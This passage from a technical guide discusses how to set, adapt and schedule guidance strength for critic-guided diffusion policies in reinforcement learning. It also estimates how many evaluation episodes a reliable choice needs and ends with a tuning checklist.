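Frans, Zhou, Lin and their colleagues did not use off-policy evaluation to choose their guidance strengths. Testing off-policy evaluation on their sweeps would take little extra work, since the simulator has already provided the true ranking of the strengths.

Without trials or a reliable evaluator, guidance that is too weak is safer than guidance that is too strong. If the true gain follows a parabola that starts at zero, as it does in the one-state example, half the best strength gives three quarters of the maximum gain, while twice the best strength gives none. A mild setting that worked on similar tasks with a similarly scaled critic is probably the best available choice.

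### Strengths that vary by state

A fixed strength applies the same rule to states where the critic separates good actions from bad and to states where its scores are mostly error. In principle, the strength should fall as the share of error rises. If the true values and errors in a state are independent and normal, with standard deviations σ_q and σ_e, the best estimate of an action's true advantage is its estimated advantage multiplied by

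σ_q² / (σ_q² + σ_e²)

Using this estimate in the exponential tilt amounts to multiplying 1/β by the same factor. The factor is one half when the two standard deviations are equal. When σ_q is 0.1 and σ_e is 1, it is about one hundredth, so the policy would stay close to the clone.

Estimating σ_e in each state is difficult because ensemble disagreement misses errors that the ensemble members share. Zhou and Levine rescale advantages to the same spread in every state. Where the actions are about equally good, this magnifies small differences that may be only noise.

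### Adapting the strength during training

*CFG-Policy* (Ding, Liu and colleagues, October 2026) proposes adjusting w automatically during online reinforcement learning. It combines a frozen exploratory policy and a trainable reward-seeking policy. At each sampling step, it weights their outputs by 1 − w and w respectively, with w between 0 and 1. The same w applies to every state and sampling step.

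The algorithm tries slightly different values of w, estimates which gives actions with higher critic values, and moves w in that direction. A constraint keeps the combined sampler at least a distance δ from the reward-seeking policy, so that exploration doesn't disappear. The algorithm measures this distance by following sampling paths and comparing the next steps the two would take from the same point. It sets δ once, after a warm-up period.

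Ding and colleagues prove that the chosen w does at least as well as the original one, assuming that the algorithm finds the best permitted w and that the critic's estimate equals the true return. If the critic were that accurate, choosing a strength by predicted value would already be safe. They acknowledge that their actual updates aren't guaranteed to improve realised return.

On HalfCheetah, a simulated running robot, the adaptive w gave higher final returns than fixed values of 0.8 and 0.98, with each of two underlying algorithms. Ding and colleagues say that tuning w for a particular task can still outperform their method. In their work, w affects only data collection, and for the final evaluation they set it to 1 and run the reward-seeking policy alone. New data can correct the critic during training, which is not possible offline.

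An offline version would have to reverse the constraint and keep the policy within a distance δ of the clone. Because the predicted value rises with the guidance strength w, the algorithm would normally increase w until the policy reached that limit, so choosing w would become choosing δ. This is a modest improvement because δ could measure how far the policy moves instead of reward, but someone would still have to find a good δ.

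### Strengths that vary by sampling step

Guidance can also change between the noisy and clean ends of sampling. Jiang and Ma extend their formula for classifier-free guidance to a strength w(t) that varies with the noise level. They show that a constant strength gives much more weight to the noisiest steps, because the usual rate of adding noise varies about a hundredfold. Their schedule is

w(t) = 1 + C·(w̄ − 1)·(1 − ᾱ)·√ᾱ / b

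where w̄ is the nominal strength, C is a scaling constant, b is the rate of adding noise, and ᾱ is the squared factor by which the noising process has shrunk the original data. Dividing by b evens out the steps, √ᾱ favours steps where more of the signal remains, and 1 − ᾱ reduces guidance near the clean end, where errors in the learned scores grow.

On three versions of the image generator Stable Diffusion, this schedule reduced oversaturated colours at high strengths and improved the balance between variety and fidelity. These tests did not involve policies, where the goal is a high return rather than a pleasing image.

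For a critic's gradient, the exact guidance given earlier for the one-state example extends to clones with other spreads. The sampler must multiply the gradient by

(1 − t)·σ² / ( β·[ (1 − t)² + t²·σ² ] )

where σ is the clone's standard deviation. The table gives this multiplier for β = 1.

| Clone's standard deviation | t = 0.1 | t = 0.5 | t = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.10 | 1.00 | 0.12 |
| 0.1 | 0.011 | 0.020 | 0.055 |

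A cloned policy with widely spread actions needs most of its guidance early in sampling, while one with narrowly spread actions needs much less guidance, with the strongest late in sampling. The spread can vary from state to state, so a schedule tuned on one kind of state may be wrong for another. A constant strength is easier to tune, and there is still little evidence for using a schedule instead in policies.

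### How many trials a choice needs

If a policy succeeds with probability p, its measured success rate over n independent episodes has a standard error of √(p(1 − p)/n). At 50% success, 50 episodes give a standard error of 7 percentage points. Reducing it to 3 points takes about 280 episodes.

Comparing two strengths is harder because both measurements are noisy. With 50 episodes each, the difference has a standard error of 10 points. If two settings are equally good, the one with stronger guidance will still score at least 10 points lower about 16% of the time. Detecting a real 10-point difference 80% of the time, at the usual 5% significance level, takes about 390 episodes per setting. Five settings would need nearly 2,000 episodes, or more than 30 hours at one minute per episode.

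Testing every strength from the same starting conditions can reduce the number of episodes needed. If the outcomes at two strengths have a correlation of 0.5 across starting conditions, half as many episodes give the same precision when comparing them. Even so, small differences remain uncertain. Ding and colleagues tested their robot policies on 64 fixed scenes. When the robot model π0.5 had to pick up two bottles, their method succeeded in ten scenes (15.62%) and ordinary fine-tuning in eight (12.50%).

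Picking the guidance strength with the best score also exaggerates that score when results are noisy. If five strengths all have a true success rate of 50% and each is tested for 50 episodes, the highest measured rate will be about 58% on average. Testing the chosen strength again on fresh episodes removes this bias. A practitioner should run these episodes with the network that will be deployed, since averages over several training seeds measure the method's performance rather than that network's.

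Giving every setting the full number of episodes is often wasteful. Fifty episodes each may be enough to rule out settings that are much worse, leaving the rest of the episodes for the two or three that remain.

### A checklist

1. Run the clone unchanged for at least 50 episodes. Record its return and the critic's average value for its actions.
2. Start with a mild strength. For best-of-N, use N = 2. For a guided sampler, choose a w that moves actions by a few per cent of the clone's spread.
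3. Raise the strength in steps, doubling it each time. Use the same starting conditions throughout.
4. At every step, log the predicted value, the distance from the clone and the measured return.
5. Continue while the return rises with the predicted value. If the predicted value rises but the return levels off or falls, repeat the last two settings with more episodes.
6. If the gap persists, stop and go back to the strongest setting at which both were still rising. If two settings are too close to separate, take the weaker one.
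7. Run the chosen setting and the clone on fresh episodes, and report those results along with the number of trials the search used.
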